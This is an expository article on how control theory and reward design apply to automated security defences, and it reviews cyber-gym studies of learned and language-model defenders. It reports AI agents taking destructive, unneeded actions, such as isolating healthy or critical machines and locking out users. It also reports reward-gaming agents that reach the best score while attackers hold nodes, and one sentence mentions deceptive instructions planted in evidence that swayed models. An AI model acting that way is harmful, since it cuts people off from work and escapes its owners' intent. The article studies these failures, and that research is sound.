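The owner can't tell from stability alone how long the return will take or how many customers will lose access on the way. Joseph Hellerstein and colleagues, who applied control theory to computing systems, therefore also judged controllers by accuracy (how close the system ends up to its target), settling time (how long it takes to get there) and overshoot (how far it goes past the target first).

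The firm's website defence, which blocks addresses to keep suspicious requests near 600 a minute, shows the trade-offs between these properties. In the table, the defence has up-to-date measurements and starts 100 requests a minute above its target. *BK* is the share of the gap it removes each minute. In the last column, hostile traffic also grows every minute by 30 requests a minute.

| *BK* | Overshoot | Time to come within 5 requests of the target | Lasting gap under a growing attack |
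|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 5 minutes | 60 |
| 1 | None | 1 minute | 30 |
| 1.5 | 50 requests | 5 minutes | 20 |
| 2.5 | Keeps growing | Never | Never settles |

The first three settings are all stable. The defence takes equally long to settle with *BK* at 0.5 or 1.5. At 1.5 it turns away 50 too many requests in the first minute, but it stays closer to the target when the attack grows. The owner can't simply choose a *BK* of 1, which looks ideal, because they set only the gain, *K*, while *B*, the number of requests that each block removes, varies with the traffic.

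### Limits on gain

Engineers usually choose a gain *K* that is safe for the worst *B* they expect. Suppose *B* can be anywhere from 0.5 to 10 and the logs arrive a minute late. With that delay, *BK* must stay below 1, so *K* must be below 0.1. The firm chooses 0.08 to leave a margin.

Because of this caution, the defence takes about 16 minutes to halve the gap if an attack comes from home computers, with a *B* of 0.5. The defence could keep re-estimating *B* and adjust its gain to match, but as Kephart pointed out, such models have to learn quickly from little data in noisy conditions.

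The guarantee also depends on the delay. If the logs arrive two minutes late, the limit on *BK* falls from 1 to about 0.62. When *B* is 10, the firm's cautious gain makes *BK* 0.8, which is above that limit, so the swings grow again. Logs are probably most likely to run late during a heavy attack, when the firm most needs the guarantee.

### Separate thresholds and minimum waits

Engineers often use hysteresis for a defence that switches between two modes, setting one threshold for tightening it and a lower one for relaxing it. If the website starts requiring a phone code when failed logins rise above 6 per cent, and stops only when they fall below 4 per cent, a rate that varies between 4.5 and 5.5 per cent no longer switches the requirement on or off. The method assumes that ordinary variation is smaller than the gap between the thresholds.

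Setting a lower threshold for relaxing the defence than for triggering it works less well when the defence itself changes the measurement. Demanding a code drives away the password-guessing programs and cuts the failure rate to 2 per cent, so with a lower threshold of 4 per cent the defence would still relax and the programs would return. A lower threshold of 1 per cent would break the cycle, but if 2 per cent is the site's normal rate, customers would have to enter codes for ever, even after the attackers had left for good. The failure rate is 2 per cent whether the attackers are waiting or gone, so no threshold on that rate can distinguish the two cases.

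A dwell time is a minimum period that the defence must spend in each mode. Suppose each change of mode makes thousands of customers log in again at once, which can triple the gap. Within either mode, the gap then shrinks by 20 per cent a minute. After *t* minutes in the new mode, a gap that was 100 before the change is at most

100 × 3 × 0.8ᵗ.

The gap is 192 after two minutes, 98 after five and 32 after ten. A defence that changed modes every two minutes could nearly double the gap each time, although each mode is stable by itself. With a dwell time of five minutes, every round ends with a smaller gap than it began with, provided that a mode change never more than triples the gap.

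The dwell time also gives an attacker five minutes after each relaxation when the defence can't tighten. The firm could allow immediate tightening and delay only relaxing, but then two changes could happen back to back and multiply the gap by nine. The strict mode would therefore have to last ten minutes to make up for both.

### A measure that must keep falling

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a more general method in 1892. The engineer looks for a function that assigns a number to every state of the system, zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the number falls by at least a fixed share at every step, the system must approach the target, as a ball that keeps losing height must approach the bottom of a bowl. Engineers call a function with these properties a Lyapunov function.

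For the website defence with fresh measurements, the square of the gap works. Each minute the defence multiplies the gap by (1 − *BK*), so it multiplies the square by (1 − *BK*)². With *K* at 0.6 and *B* anywhere between 0.5 and 3, that factor is never more than 0.64. The square therefore falls by at least 36 per cent a minute, however *B* changes within that range from minute to minute. A gap that starts at 100 will be below 11 within ten minutes.

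Finding a suitable function is often the hard part, and failing to find one does not prove that a defence is unstable. For example, when the same defence has a *BK* of 0.5 and its logs arrive a minute late, the gap falls to zero and then to −25, so its square rises from 0 to 625. The defence is still stable, but proving this requires a different function that also includes the previous minute's gap.

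### A perfectly stable lockout

Suppose the firm's account defence suspends one of the 2,000 staff accounts every minute and never restores any. The expected number of compromised accounts still in use can serve as its Lyapunov function. Every suspension lowers this number and nothing raises it. It reaches zero after 33 hours and 20 minutes, when every account has been suspended, and stays there.

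This controller is excellent by the four measures, but it leaves nobody at the firm able to log in. It is stable, hits its target exactly, and has no overshoot, and an engineer can state its settling time to the minute. No burst of password guessing can disturb its final state.

The mathematics is correct, but the engineer has to specify which states are acceptable before the analysis can begin. Here, someone chose the state that is optimal under a goal with no penalty for lockouts. Suppose the function instead adds $10,000 for each expected stolen account and $100 for each innocent employee locked out. Suspending an employee with a 0.001 per cent chance of being compromised lowers the first part by ten cents and raises the second by almost $100. The function rises, so the attempted proof fails. Stability analysis can therefore detect this overreach once someone has included a penalty for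 lockouts in the function.

A stable lockout can be worse than an oscillating one, which lets people back in now and then. The overloaded states behind metastable failures are also stable in this sense, at least against small disturbances.

### Route flap damping

Internet routers have used hysteresis to limit instability since the 1990s. The method's record is a good example of how a plausible fix can go wrong.

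The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Their routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell neighbouring networks which blocks of addresses, called prefixes, they can reach and by what path. In the early 1990s, each failure of a single faulty line could create extra work for every router with a full routing table. Smith and Panigl (2006), in *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route-flap Damping*, recalled that the load was sometimes high enough to crash routers.

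Route flap damping, which dates from 1993, makes a router ignore a route that changes too often. Its goals, according to Villamizar (1998), in *BGP Route Flap Damping*, included preventing sustained oscillation without slowing recovery for generally well-behaved routes. The router keeps a penalty score for each prefix and each neighbour. On Cisco routers with the default settings:

- A withdrawal of the route adds 1,000 points, and a change of path adds 500.
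- The score halves every 15 minutes.
- Above 2,000 points the router stops using the route. It starts again when the score falls below 750, or after an hour at most.

A route that fails three times at two-minute intervals reaches about 2,740 points, and the router ignores it for 28 minutes. RIPE, a forum of European network operators, was confident enough in the method to recommend a set of damping parameters for every internet provider and ask router makers to adopt them as defaults (Panigl, Schmitz and colleagues, 2001).

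The next year, *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) showed that a route could collect this penalty by failing once. In the paper's worked example, five networks all connect to one another, network 1 has the route to a website, and a customer connects only to network 5. When network 1 withdraws its route, the other networks still hold older reports that their neighbours can reach the site, so network 5 tries a path through network 2 and then two longer detours. It announces each path to the customer before withdrawing the route. The customer's router counts three path changes and a withdrawal, which add up to just under 2,500 points. When the site comes back, the router ignores the route to it for at least 15 minutes.

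In larger simulated groups of networks, one withdrawal and re-announcement of a route delayed recovery by up to 60 minutes, the longest suppression the settings allow. Without damping, recovery took less than 30 seconds. BGP also has a second stabiliser, a kind of dwell time, because a router that has just announced a route normally holds back further changes for 30 seconds. When Mao and colleagues cut this delay to five seconds, recovery took longer because networks announced more of their detours, which increased the penalties.

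These simulations treated each network as a single router and left out the policies that limit which paths real networks accept. But the team also reproduced the effect on Cisco and Juniper routers in a testbed, and Smith and Panigl cited measurements in which one withdrawal produced 41 routing events a few networks away. Each router followed its rule correctly, but the score counted messages, and a single failure produces more messages when there are more alternative paths to try.

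Mao and colleagues proposed ignoring the steadily worse paths that follow a failure, which removed the problem in every layout they studied, but the industry showed no interest. In 2006 Smith and Panigl, who had helped write the 2001 advice, recommended against damping altogether because "the cure has become worse than the disease". Faster routers had also made the problem that damping was meant to solve less serious.

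Damping returned in 2013 with a much higher threshold. Bush, Pelsser and colleagues (2013) noted in *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping* that 3 per cent of prefixes caused 36 per cent of routing updates, so a router could save much work by ignoring only the worst prefixes. Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014) give the current advice of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*. Their figures come from one week of measurements in 2010.

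| Suppression threshold | Prefixes suppressed | Share of all prefixes | Reduction in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43,342 | 13.16% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 4,352 | 1.32% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 720 | 0.22% | 11% |

They recommend a threshold of at least 6,000, or at least 12,000 for conservative operators. Moving from 2,000 to 6,000 gives up more than half of the saving but suppresses 90 per cent fewer prefixes. Some of the 43,342 really were unstable, so that figure overstates the number of mistakes. They also suggest a test mode in which the router calculates penalties without acting on them, so an operator can see whom a setting would cut off. They warn that an attacker can fake flapping to make routers ignore a victim's addresses. A higher threshold should make this slightly harder.

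Pelsser and colleagues advised router makers to keep the old defaults to avoid breaking existing networks. An operator who turns damping on without changing the settings may therefore still get the discredited threshold. In *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*, Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020) found damping in at least 9 per cent of the networks they measured, mostly with outdated default settings. randy (2026), a contributor to a network operators' mailing list, was still citing that study in March for the extent of the problem.

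### Looking for instability while the system runs

Operators used damping for years before researchers identified its harm. A monitor that looks for misbehaving loops might find such faults sooner. Heo and Abdelzaher built one in *Adaptguard* (2009) for adaptive systems that no longer behave as their designers assumed. The monitor needs no prior model of the system. It looks for a self-reinforcing "vicious cycle", identifies the runaway adaptive loop and disconnects it. It then substitutes a conservative open-loop setting, which doesn't react to measurements, until further notice.

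Blocking more addresses should reduce suspicious traffic on the firm's website. But if customers' apps responded to a block by retrying through new addresses that also looked suspicious, more blocking would increase suspicious traffic, which would lead to still more blocking. A monitor like AdaptGuard could detect this reversal and replace the growing block list with a short, fixed one.

Heo and Abdelzaher tested AdaptGuard by injecting software faults into adaptive systems with typical control loops, and reported that it anticipated instability. Heo's doctoral thesis, *Performance composability* (2011), includes this work and also examines a clash between a server's admission controller and a Linux safeguard against livelock, a state in which a computer is so busy accepting new work that it finishes none. The thesis adds a check for such conflicts that engineers can run when they first combine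 components.

The tests used faults the researchers had chosen, so they are better evidence about accidents than about intruders. An intruder who could imitate a vicious cycle might get the defence disconnected, and a fixed setting can't adjust to an attack that changes. *WASL* (Pervaiz, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder approach for cloud systems. When separately designed modules interfere with one another, this approach changes how fast each module adapts and leaves it connected.

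Runtime monitoring needs fewer assumptions than stability analysis but gives no guarantee in advance. The two can also be combined. Jiang, Xu and colleagues propose a detector for departures from the model behind a proof. They say such departures often threaten these guarantees in practice.

### Coarse actions, attackers and learned policies

The equations above let the website defence remove any amount of traffic, but each real response action removes a fixed amount. Suppose the only address left to block belongs to a mobile network and carries 250 suspicious requests a minute, and the gap is 100. Blocking the address moves the gap to −150, and lifting the block moves it back to 100. The defence can alternate between the two forever, or it can follow a rule to act only when the action would shrink the gap, in which case it stops at 100. With that rule, the engineer can prove only that the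 gap will end up within 125 requests a minute of the target, which is half the amount the block removes. If the only available action is to cut the firm's whole outside link, the same bound is so wide that it guarantees little.

An attacker can also push *B* outside the range that the Lyapunov argument covers, which is 0.5 to 3. If the attacker moves to addresses that each carry ten suspicious requests a minute, *BK* becomes 6 and the defence multiplies the gap by −5 every minute, so a gap of 100 becomes −500. The remedy is to design for a wider range with a lower gain, which makes every response slower.

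Some attacks do damage without breaking any assumption. The timed bursts that Guirguis and colleagues studied rely on the server recovering after each one, just as a stable system should. A proof of recovery doesn't limit the number of disturbances or the harm done during each one. *The Case for Robust Adaptation* (Noor, Ali-Eldin and colleagues, 2019) even calls autonomic resource management a vulnerability in itself.

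Learned policies are harder to analyse because nobody wrote down the relation between what the defence measures and what it does. A neural network has equations, but they can contain millions of numbers, and a small change in the input may change the chosen action entirely. Good behaviour throughout training may not carry over to new conditions. Wang, Hoffmann and Lu (2022) warn that a learned controller can crash the system it manages when real conditions don't match its training data, for example if it was trained only on small requests to a web server.

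Even when nobody can analyse a policy, its owner can still prove a limit on its effects by restricting its actions from outside. Suppose the firm's cap allows at most 20 suspensions in any 60 minutes, and the help desk restores 20 accounts an hour. Then no more than 20 suspended accounts are ever waiting to be restored, whatever the policy computes. The proof depends only on a working cap and a staffed help desk. But the policy could still suspend the payroll software's account as one of the 20.

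Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes external limits for AI agents that run a company's systems. Every action must carry a verified authorisation. Goujon argues that this holds by construction if a correct checkpoint covers every route by which an agent can act, the cryptographic keys are safe, and the action carried out is the one the checkpoint verified. An order to suspend all 2,000 accounts would satisfy this guarantee if the firm's policy authorised it. The proposal's other aims, such as repairing faults in under a minute, are design targets that Goujon has not yet tested.

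## What do tests of trained defensive agents show?

Engineers can seldom prove how a learned policy will behave, so most of the evidence comes from cyber gyms, the simulated networks in which researchers train and test defensive agents. Because a gym has no real users, an agent can make thousands of mistakes without locking anyone out, but tests show the harm a defence does to its owner only if the designers included that harm in the simulation.

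### Inside a cyber gym

CAGE 2, released in 2022 for a public competition, is among the most widely used gyms. It has four parts:

- *Network.* There are 13 hosts, or computers, in three groups. Five are users' machines, four belong to the enterprise group (including the defender's own machine), and four belong to the operational group, which contains a critical server.
- *Attacker.* A scripted program breaks into one host after another to reach and disrupt that server. One version knows the shortest route and another has to explore.
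- *Actions.* At each step the defender sees a partial description of the network and can act on one host. It can analyse the host or plant a decoy service there. It can "remove" an intruder who has only ordinary user access. It can also "restore" the host to a known clean state, which gets rid of any intruder but disrupts whatever the host was doing.
- *Reward.* The agent collects penalties. Each step costs 0.1 points for every user's machine under an intruder's full control and 1 point for every enterprise host. Disruption of the critical server costs 10 points, and each restore costs 1.

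A restore therefore carries the same penalty as leaving an intruder in control of a user's machine for ten steps, or of an enterprise host for one. An agent that learns these penalties should restore enterprise hosts immediately and often leave users' machines unrestored. The penalty for a restore is also the same whether the host is idle or fifty people depend on it.

Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, examined the agents that came first and third in the competition. About 65 to 70 per cent of their restores were on hosts where the intruder had only user access, so the milder "remove" action would have worked just as well without the one-point penalty. Some of these restores may have been reasonable caution, since the agents had incomplete information. But the penalties for unnecessary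 restores did not keep either agent out of the top three.

### Five reward functions compared

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) used two gyms to test whether elaborate reward functions like this one produce good defenders. In Yawning Titan, the more abstract one, the nodes form a line, and the attacker enters at a fixed point and attacks on 90 per cent of steps, always successfully. The defender can scan the network, restore a node or, in the fuller version, place a decoy. The other gym, MiniCAGE, is a faster version of CAGE 2 with the same network and rules.

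The researchers trained 25 agents from scratch for each reward function and setting, and tested each agent in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. They compared all the agents by the highest number of nodes compromised at any point during each step. Ordinary scoring uses only the state at the end of a step, so it misses a node that the attacker takes and the defender restores within the same step.

The Yawning Titan results below are averages over networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 nodes, with decoys available.

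| Reward at each step | Compromised nodes, on average |
|---|---|
| +1 if no node is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 |
| +1 if no node is compromised | 2.69 |
| −1 for each compromised node, plus charges for actions | 6.21 |
| −1 for each compromised node | 6.29 |
| −1 if all nodes are compromised | 10.29 |

The best simple reward left about a third as many nodes compromised as the complex one, and it also ranked first under a second training algorithm. One figure behind the table must be wrong, because the breakdown by network size lists 8.73 compromised nodes for the complex reward on a network that has only five. The complex reward's overall average of 6.21 is consistent with a value of about 1.65 for that network. Using 8.73 would raise the average to 7.63 and drop the complex reward to fourth place, but the two best rewards would lead by a wide margin either way.

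The reward that only punished total defeat did worst because it gave the agents little to learn from. On a 50-node network, losing 49 nodes earns the same score as losing none. As an agent improves, it also receives the penalty less often, so it has less incentive to improve further. In one setting, these agents earned an average reward of 0.0, the best possible, while the attacker held 9.3 nodes. As in specification gaming, the agents met the stated goal without achieving its purpose.

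Rewarding a clean network avoids this problem because every episode starts with one, so the agent earns the reward from the beginning and can detect when it stops. Bates and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to other fields. The results also depended heavily on the order of moves. When the attacker always moved first, the best reward held the average to 0.90 nodes, the minimum possible against an attacker who strikes on 90 per cent of steps. When the order was random, the average rose to 4.50, and on the 50-node network alone it was about 18.

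### The same rewards in MiniCAGE

The results in MiniCAGE were less clear. Bates and colleagues adapted the rewards to its network, replacing "all nodes compromised" with a successful attack on the critical server. They used the standard CAGE 2 reward as the complex reward.

| Reward | Compromised hosts, on average | Average in the worst 5% of results | Hits on the critical server per episode | Restores per 100 steps |
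|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 | 66 |
| Clean network, with a penalty for server hits | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 | 75 |
| Penalty for server hits only | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 | 29 |
| Standard CAGE 2 reward | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 | 86 |

The simplest reward had the best (lowest) average, but it was only a little better than the standard reward's, and their confidence intervals overlap slightly. Its worst results were clearly worse than the standard reward's, and its agents let the attacker hit the critical server about nine times as often. Agents penalised only for server hits suffered the most hits, which again suggests that agents learn little from a rare penalty.

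Of the two main groups of agents, those trained on the standard reward often let the attacker take full control of enterprise hosts but nearly always prevented the final attack. Those trained on the clean-network reward kept the attacker mostly on users' machines, but the server was exposed when that failed. Bates and colleagues think further tuning might fix this. They also argue that no real organisation could accept a defence that sacrifices its enterprise hosts.

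Whether an owner would accept that trade depends on how harmful they consider a server hit. Over 100 steps, the clean-network agents had about 12 fewer host-steps of compromise (one host-step is one host compromised for one step) but 0.25 more server hits. If all hosts are equally valuable, these agents do better overall only when a server hit does less harm than about 48 host-steps of compromise. A firm that runs its payroll on that server might well consider a hit more harmful than that.

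Bates and colleagues also conclude that simple rewards can lead agents to use costly actions sparingly without an explicit penalty. Their appendices only partly support this. In MiniCAGE, the clean-network agents restored less than the standard ones, and 63 of their 66 restores were on users' machines, but they still restored a host on two steps out of three. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, agents trained on either of the two best rewards restored a node on every step, compared with 81 steps in 100 for agents trained on the complex reward. When the defender moved first, the clean-network agents relied on decoys and restored less than once per episode. The agents seem to have restored less when something else worked better, rather than because they had learned that restores are costly.

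The common measure can't show this difference because it counts compromised nodes but not disruption. By that measure, the firm with 2,000 staff accounts would do best to suspend them all. The gyms prevent anything so drastic by allowing agents only one action per step. The study is therefore good evidence about which rewards keep attackers out, but much weaker evidence about how those rewards affect employees' ability to work.

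### A review of 66 papers

The three researchers also contributed to *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a wider review of deep reinforcement learning in security. It covers 66 papers published between 2018 and 2025, selected from 1,603 for their relevance and academic standing. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for 11 pitfalls in modelling, training, evaluation and deployment. They agreed on 81.5 per cent of their judgements and settled the rest by discussion, choosing the milder verdict when the evidence was ambiguous.

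Each of the 66 papers had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8. Researchers had modelled the security problem incorrectly in 17 papers (25.8 per cent) and made minor modelling errors in six more. To explain why this matters, McFadden and colleagues describe a network defence policy that locks all accounts because of a misaligned reward. Such a policy can score well but be useless. They give this as an illustration and do not report that any agent in these papers behaved this way.

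Most of the modelling errors were in how a simulation represented the system's state and how that state changes, so the 25.8 per cent figure is not the share of papers with a badly chosen reward. Only 7 of the 66 papers were about autonomous network defence, and the rest covered tasks such as detecting intrusions and disguising malware. The review also excluded papers on teams of learning agents.

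### Adding simulated users

CAGE 4, the latest competition, addresses some of CAGE 2's gaps. Five agents defend a larger network whose layout changes between episodes. Simulated users work on the hosts, and the defenders lose points whenever those users can't do their jobs. The users' ordinary behaviour can also set off false alarms. Restoring a host takes five steps, during which it is unavailable.

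The resulting scores are still hard to read as a measure of disruption. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited the two defenders that other researchers use for comparison, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. They found that the simulator also subtracts one point for every restore, a penalty missing from the published reward tables. This penalty made up 41.4 per cent of KEEP's total loss, or nearly 80 restores per 500-step episode. It also accounted for 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders, so H-MARL's lead came mostly from requesting fewer restores.

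By KEEP's own criterion, only 45.6 per cent of its restores were correct. A defender can evidently rank among the best in a gym with simulated users and still take many unnecessary actions. The penalty for a restore is a crude deterrent because, as in CAGE 2, it doesn't depend on how many users the restore affects. The simulator even penalises restores that it discards because the agent is busy with something else.

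Small differences in these scores may be due to chance. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and Rice and colleagues found that two runs of the same policy on the same 100 test episodes could differ by up to 14.9 points. Only 4.65 points separated first and second place in the competition. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with a repaired version of its training program, the average scores ranged from −190 to −317.

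### Language models as defenders

Language models don't need to be trained in a simulated environment, and they already have general knowledge of what companies need. But in tests that measure disruption, this knowledge doesn't reliably lead them to respond proportionately.

In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested a team of agents built on GPT-4o mini in CAGE 4. The team averaged −2,547 across several attackers, compared with −493 for trained agents based on KEEP. Against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting services, it did worse than no defence. Each test ran for only two episodes, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Castro and colleagues object that the score reflects lost availability and does not always show how much control an attacker has gained.

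An agent built on a different model, o3-mini, worked alongside four trained agents. It avoided restoring hosts, perhaps because it was told in the prompt that this would disrupt users. The prompt included no reward values, so the agent had no figures for weighing that disruption against the harm of leaving an intruder in place.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) found the opposite tendency. Four models each investigated 40 simulated break-ins that began with a fraudulent email. They could isolate a machine, block a web domain or reset a user's account. The last column of the table below is calculated from the two before it.

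| Model | Average reward | Incidents in which it acted | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Wrong action, as a share of incidents in which it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.07 | 40 | 33 | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3.45 | 37 | 26 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 2.61 | 30 | 23 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.37 | 25 | 18 | 72% |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they usually acted against something harmless as well. Barnes concludes that they lack restraint more than skill at detection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks the most careful, with wrong actions in 45 per cent of all incidents, but most of its advantage comes from the 15 incidents in which it took no action, and the scoring does not penalise failing to contain an attack. The reward ranked the model with the fewest wrong actions last because it capped the penalties for them. The tests included no human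 analysts for comparison, so it is unclear how unusual these error rates are.

The prompts may explain part of the contrast between the two studies. Castro's described the harm a restore does, while Barnes's listed every containment tool with examples of how to use it. The models and tasks differed too, so this is only a guess.

The form in which an agent receives evidence can matter even more. In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) used a practice network of real Windows and Linux machines. In one test, they fed raw security logs to GPT-4o mini and recorded its orders without carrying them out. Of 469 orders, 18 were correct and 313 would have isolated the defender's own machine. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ordered 20 isolations in 20 attempts, all wrong, including 11 of a workstation that controls industrial equipment. When software first condensed the logs into a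 short list of suspects and targets, GPT-4o mini issued only four orders, all correct, though four is a small sample.

Boboila and colleagues then combined fixed rules for familiar attacks with a language model for ambiguous ones. In one scenario, an intruder with a stolen administrator password targeted five financial files. The rules alone protected none of them, while the combined system protected all five in each of three trials by blocking network logins for the administrator account and isolating the finance workstation.

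Their score, which runs from 0 to 1, includes a penalty for isolating or restarting machines that the attacker has not reached. Blocking an account incurs no penalty, although it also shuts out the real administrators. The penalty can reduce the score by at most 20 per cent. A defence that kept the attacker out by isolating every clean machine at the start could therefore still score 0.8, which is more than the 0.74 the combined system scored on the most basic of the seven attacks.

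In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) entered agents built on Claude Sonnet 4 in 23 matches of 15 minutes. In each match, two teams attacked each other's machine while defending their own, and earned points for keeping their services running. Of the 46 teams, 54.3 per cent patched at least one flaw. Only 23.9 per cent did so while keeping their services fully available throughout, and 15.2 per cent did both and also kept intruders out. The defensive agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

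Patching can't explain all the lost service. In the match results, 14 of the 25 teams that patched had interruptions, as did 7 of the 21 that didn't. A difference this small could be due to chance. The opposing team or the agents' other changes may have caused some of the interruptions.

Newer models are better at investigating incidents, but that is a separate skill from responding to them. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, gave several newer models 31 questions about two recorded incidents, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9 per cent of the points. The data had been public for years, so the models may have remembered some answers. They also took no response actions, so the test didn't measure whether they would isolate the wrong machine.

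### What the simulations leave out

Above all, no real users take part in the gyms. The simulated users in CAGE 4 do local work and access services, and the defenders lose points when they can't. A real payroll clerk who is locked out may try the old password ten times, borrow a colleague's account or wait all afternoon for the help desk. These reactions change how much harm the lockout does, and some of them look suspicious to the detector. Losing access for an hour also does more harm on payday than on an ordinary day, but a fixed penalty per restore doesn't reflect that difference.

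The attackers are also mostly too predictable. Those in CAGE 2 and CAGE 4 follow fixed scripts, and even changing the script can greatly affect the results. KEEP's losses rose about sixfold when Rice and colleagues substituted an attacker that concentrated on disrupting services. Boboila and colleagues excluded attackers who adapt to the defence or target the defender itself, so their tests can't show whether someone could provoke the system into isolating healthy machines. Barnes did plant deceptive instructions in the evidence, and the most effective kind, which imitated ordinary security messages, influenced the models' actions in 15 to 25 per cent of cases.

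Researchers also have almost nothing to check the gyms against. Rice and colleagues know of no organisation that defends its live network with an agent that learned its responses through reinforcement learning. Without such a deployment, nobody can compare an agent's penalties in a gym with the number of employees it would lock out in practice.

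## How should a security goal be specified?

Kephart and Chess expected self-managing systems to greatly reduce human error, but also to magnify the consequences of any mistake people made in specifying goals. Such mistakes would be hard to trace because a policy affects the system's behaviour only indirectly. They asked engineers to help people specify goals correctly and to make systems behave reasonably when the goals are wrong.

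For the first task, they wanted tools that gave people enough options without overwhelming them with questions. For the second, they wanted systems to reject goals that were inconsistent, implausible, dangerous or impossible with the available resources. Systems have to check the plans for meeting a goal as well as its wording. For example, a planner may find that the best way to satisfy the harmless-looking goal "Contain any compromised account" is to suspend all 2,000 of the firm's accounts.

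Here is that instruction in four more careful forms.

| Approach | The instruction in that form |
|---|---|
| Utility function | Minimise expected losses, counting $10,000 for each stolen account left open and $50 for each hour an employee can't work |
| Hard limits | Minimise stolen accounts in use, but never suspend more than 20 accounts at once |
| Side-effect penalty | Minimise stolen accounts in use, with a charge for changing what people at the firm are able to do |
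| Uncertainty about the goal | Treat the instruction as evidence of what the owner wants, and avoid actions that would be disastrous under another plausible reading |

### Pricing lost service

The most developed work on weighing a defence's side effects concerns Znn, an example news website modelled on sites such as CNN. In *Architecture-Based Self-Protecting Software Systems*, Yuan, Malek and colleagues (2013) protected Znn with Rainbow, a control layer that keeps an up-to-date model of a system's parts and connections. They wanted to stop denial-of-service attacks "with minimal client service disruption".

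Schmerl, Cámara and colleagues (2014), in *Architecture-Based Self-Protection*, put numbers on that aim. Their defence weighs four things: response time for legitimate visitors, the percentage of clients that are malicious, the number of servers it has to run, and the annoyance its own actions cause. It chooses among three strategies:

- *Outgun* adds servers and sends simpler pages, for example text without video.
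- *Eliminate* drops all requests from blacklisted clients and limits the rate of other requests.
- *Challenge* makes visitors prove they are human and log in again.

For each strategy, the defence adds the expected changes to the current state. In one example, response time falls from 1,500 to 1,250 milliseconds and malicious clients from 90 to 10 per cent, while annoyance rises from 0 to 50. The defence then converts each result into a score *u* between 0 and 1, multiplies it by the owner's weight *w*, and adds the four products:

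utility = *w*₁ × *u*(response time) + *w*₂ × *u*(malicious clients) + *w*₃ × *u*(cost) + *w*₄ × *u*(annoyance).

The ranking below uses two sets of weights from the study. In the order of the formula, the "security" weights are 0.15, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.15, and the "customer" weights are 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3. The ranking scores response times on a curve that Garlan (2016) gave for the same site, with 0.90 at 500 milliseconds, 0.50 at 1,500 and zero at 4,000. The outcomes and the other scoring rules are invented. The scores for malicious clients and annoyance fall in proportion as each increases, and using one, two or three servers scores 1, 0.5 or 0.

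| Response | Response time | Malicious clients | Servers | Annoyance | Utility, security weights | Utility, customer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,500 ms | 40% | 2 | 0 | 0.635 | 0.680 |
| Outgun | 500 ms | 40% | 3 | 0 | 0.645 | **0.750** |
| Eliminate | 500 ms | 5% | 2 | 60 | **0.815** | 0.725 |
| Challenge | 1,000 ms | 15% | 2 | 50 | 0.740 | 0.665 |

Blocking clients scores highest with the security weights, while paying for another server scores highest with the customer weights. With the customer weights, Challenge scores worse than doing nothing, and Outgun leads Eliminate so narrowly that a small error in the predictions would reverse their order. If Eliminate caused an annoyance of 50 instead of 60, it would score 0.755 and win.

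Including annoyance in the sum doesn't rule out a total lockout. Suppose the defence could refuse every visitor and run a single idle server. There would be no malicious clients, and a poorly designed monitor might record the response time as zero. This plan would score 0.85 with the security weights, higher than any row in the table, because losing all the customers lowers the score by only the 0.15 assigned to annoyance. In a weighted sum, enough success on one objective can make up for complete failure on another. Schmerl and colleagues' defence couldn't choose this plan because it had no tactic for refusing everyone.

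### Checking plans before use

An owner can look for bad choices before switching a defence on, for example with a probabilistic model checker. This program takes a system's possible states and the probability of each move between them, and calculates what to expect from every state. Schmerl and colleagues gave one such program, PRISM, the states of the news site, the effects of each tactic and the decision tree of each strategy. PRISM then calculated which strategy the defence would choose at every combination of response time (up to 4,000 milliseconds) and percentage of malicious clients.

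| Weights, in the order of the formula | Outgun chosen | Eliminate chosen | Challenge chosen | Average gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15, 0.6, 0.1, 0.15 | 11.54% | 49.44% | 39.02% | 0.197 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 | 26.92% | 49.06% | 24.02% | 0.217 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 | 15.38% | 72.42% | 12.20% | 0.145 |

The chosen strategy did not lower expected utility in any state. In the table, doubling the weight on annoyance hardly changed how often the defence chose Eliminate and mainly replaced Challenge with Outgun, so owners who choose the second set of weights to please their customers may be disappointed. These figures are shares of the possible states, though, and the site may spend most of its time in a few of them.

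The check can't reveal a wrong weight, because it measures the gain with the same utility function that selected the strategy. It also relies on the owner's estimates of what each tactic does. Yuan's dissertation, *Architecture-Based Self-Protecting Software Systems* (2016), which has the same title as the earlier paper, describes software that learns from a system's history which parts normally interact. This information might help a planner predict that suspending the payroll software's account would stop salary payments, but Yuan used it mainly to detect attacks.

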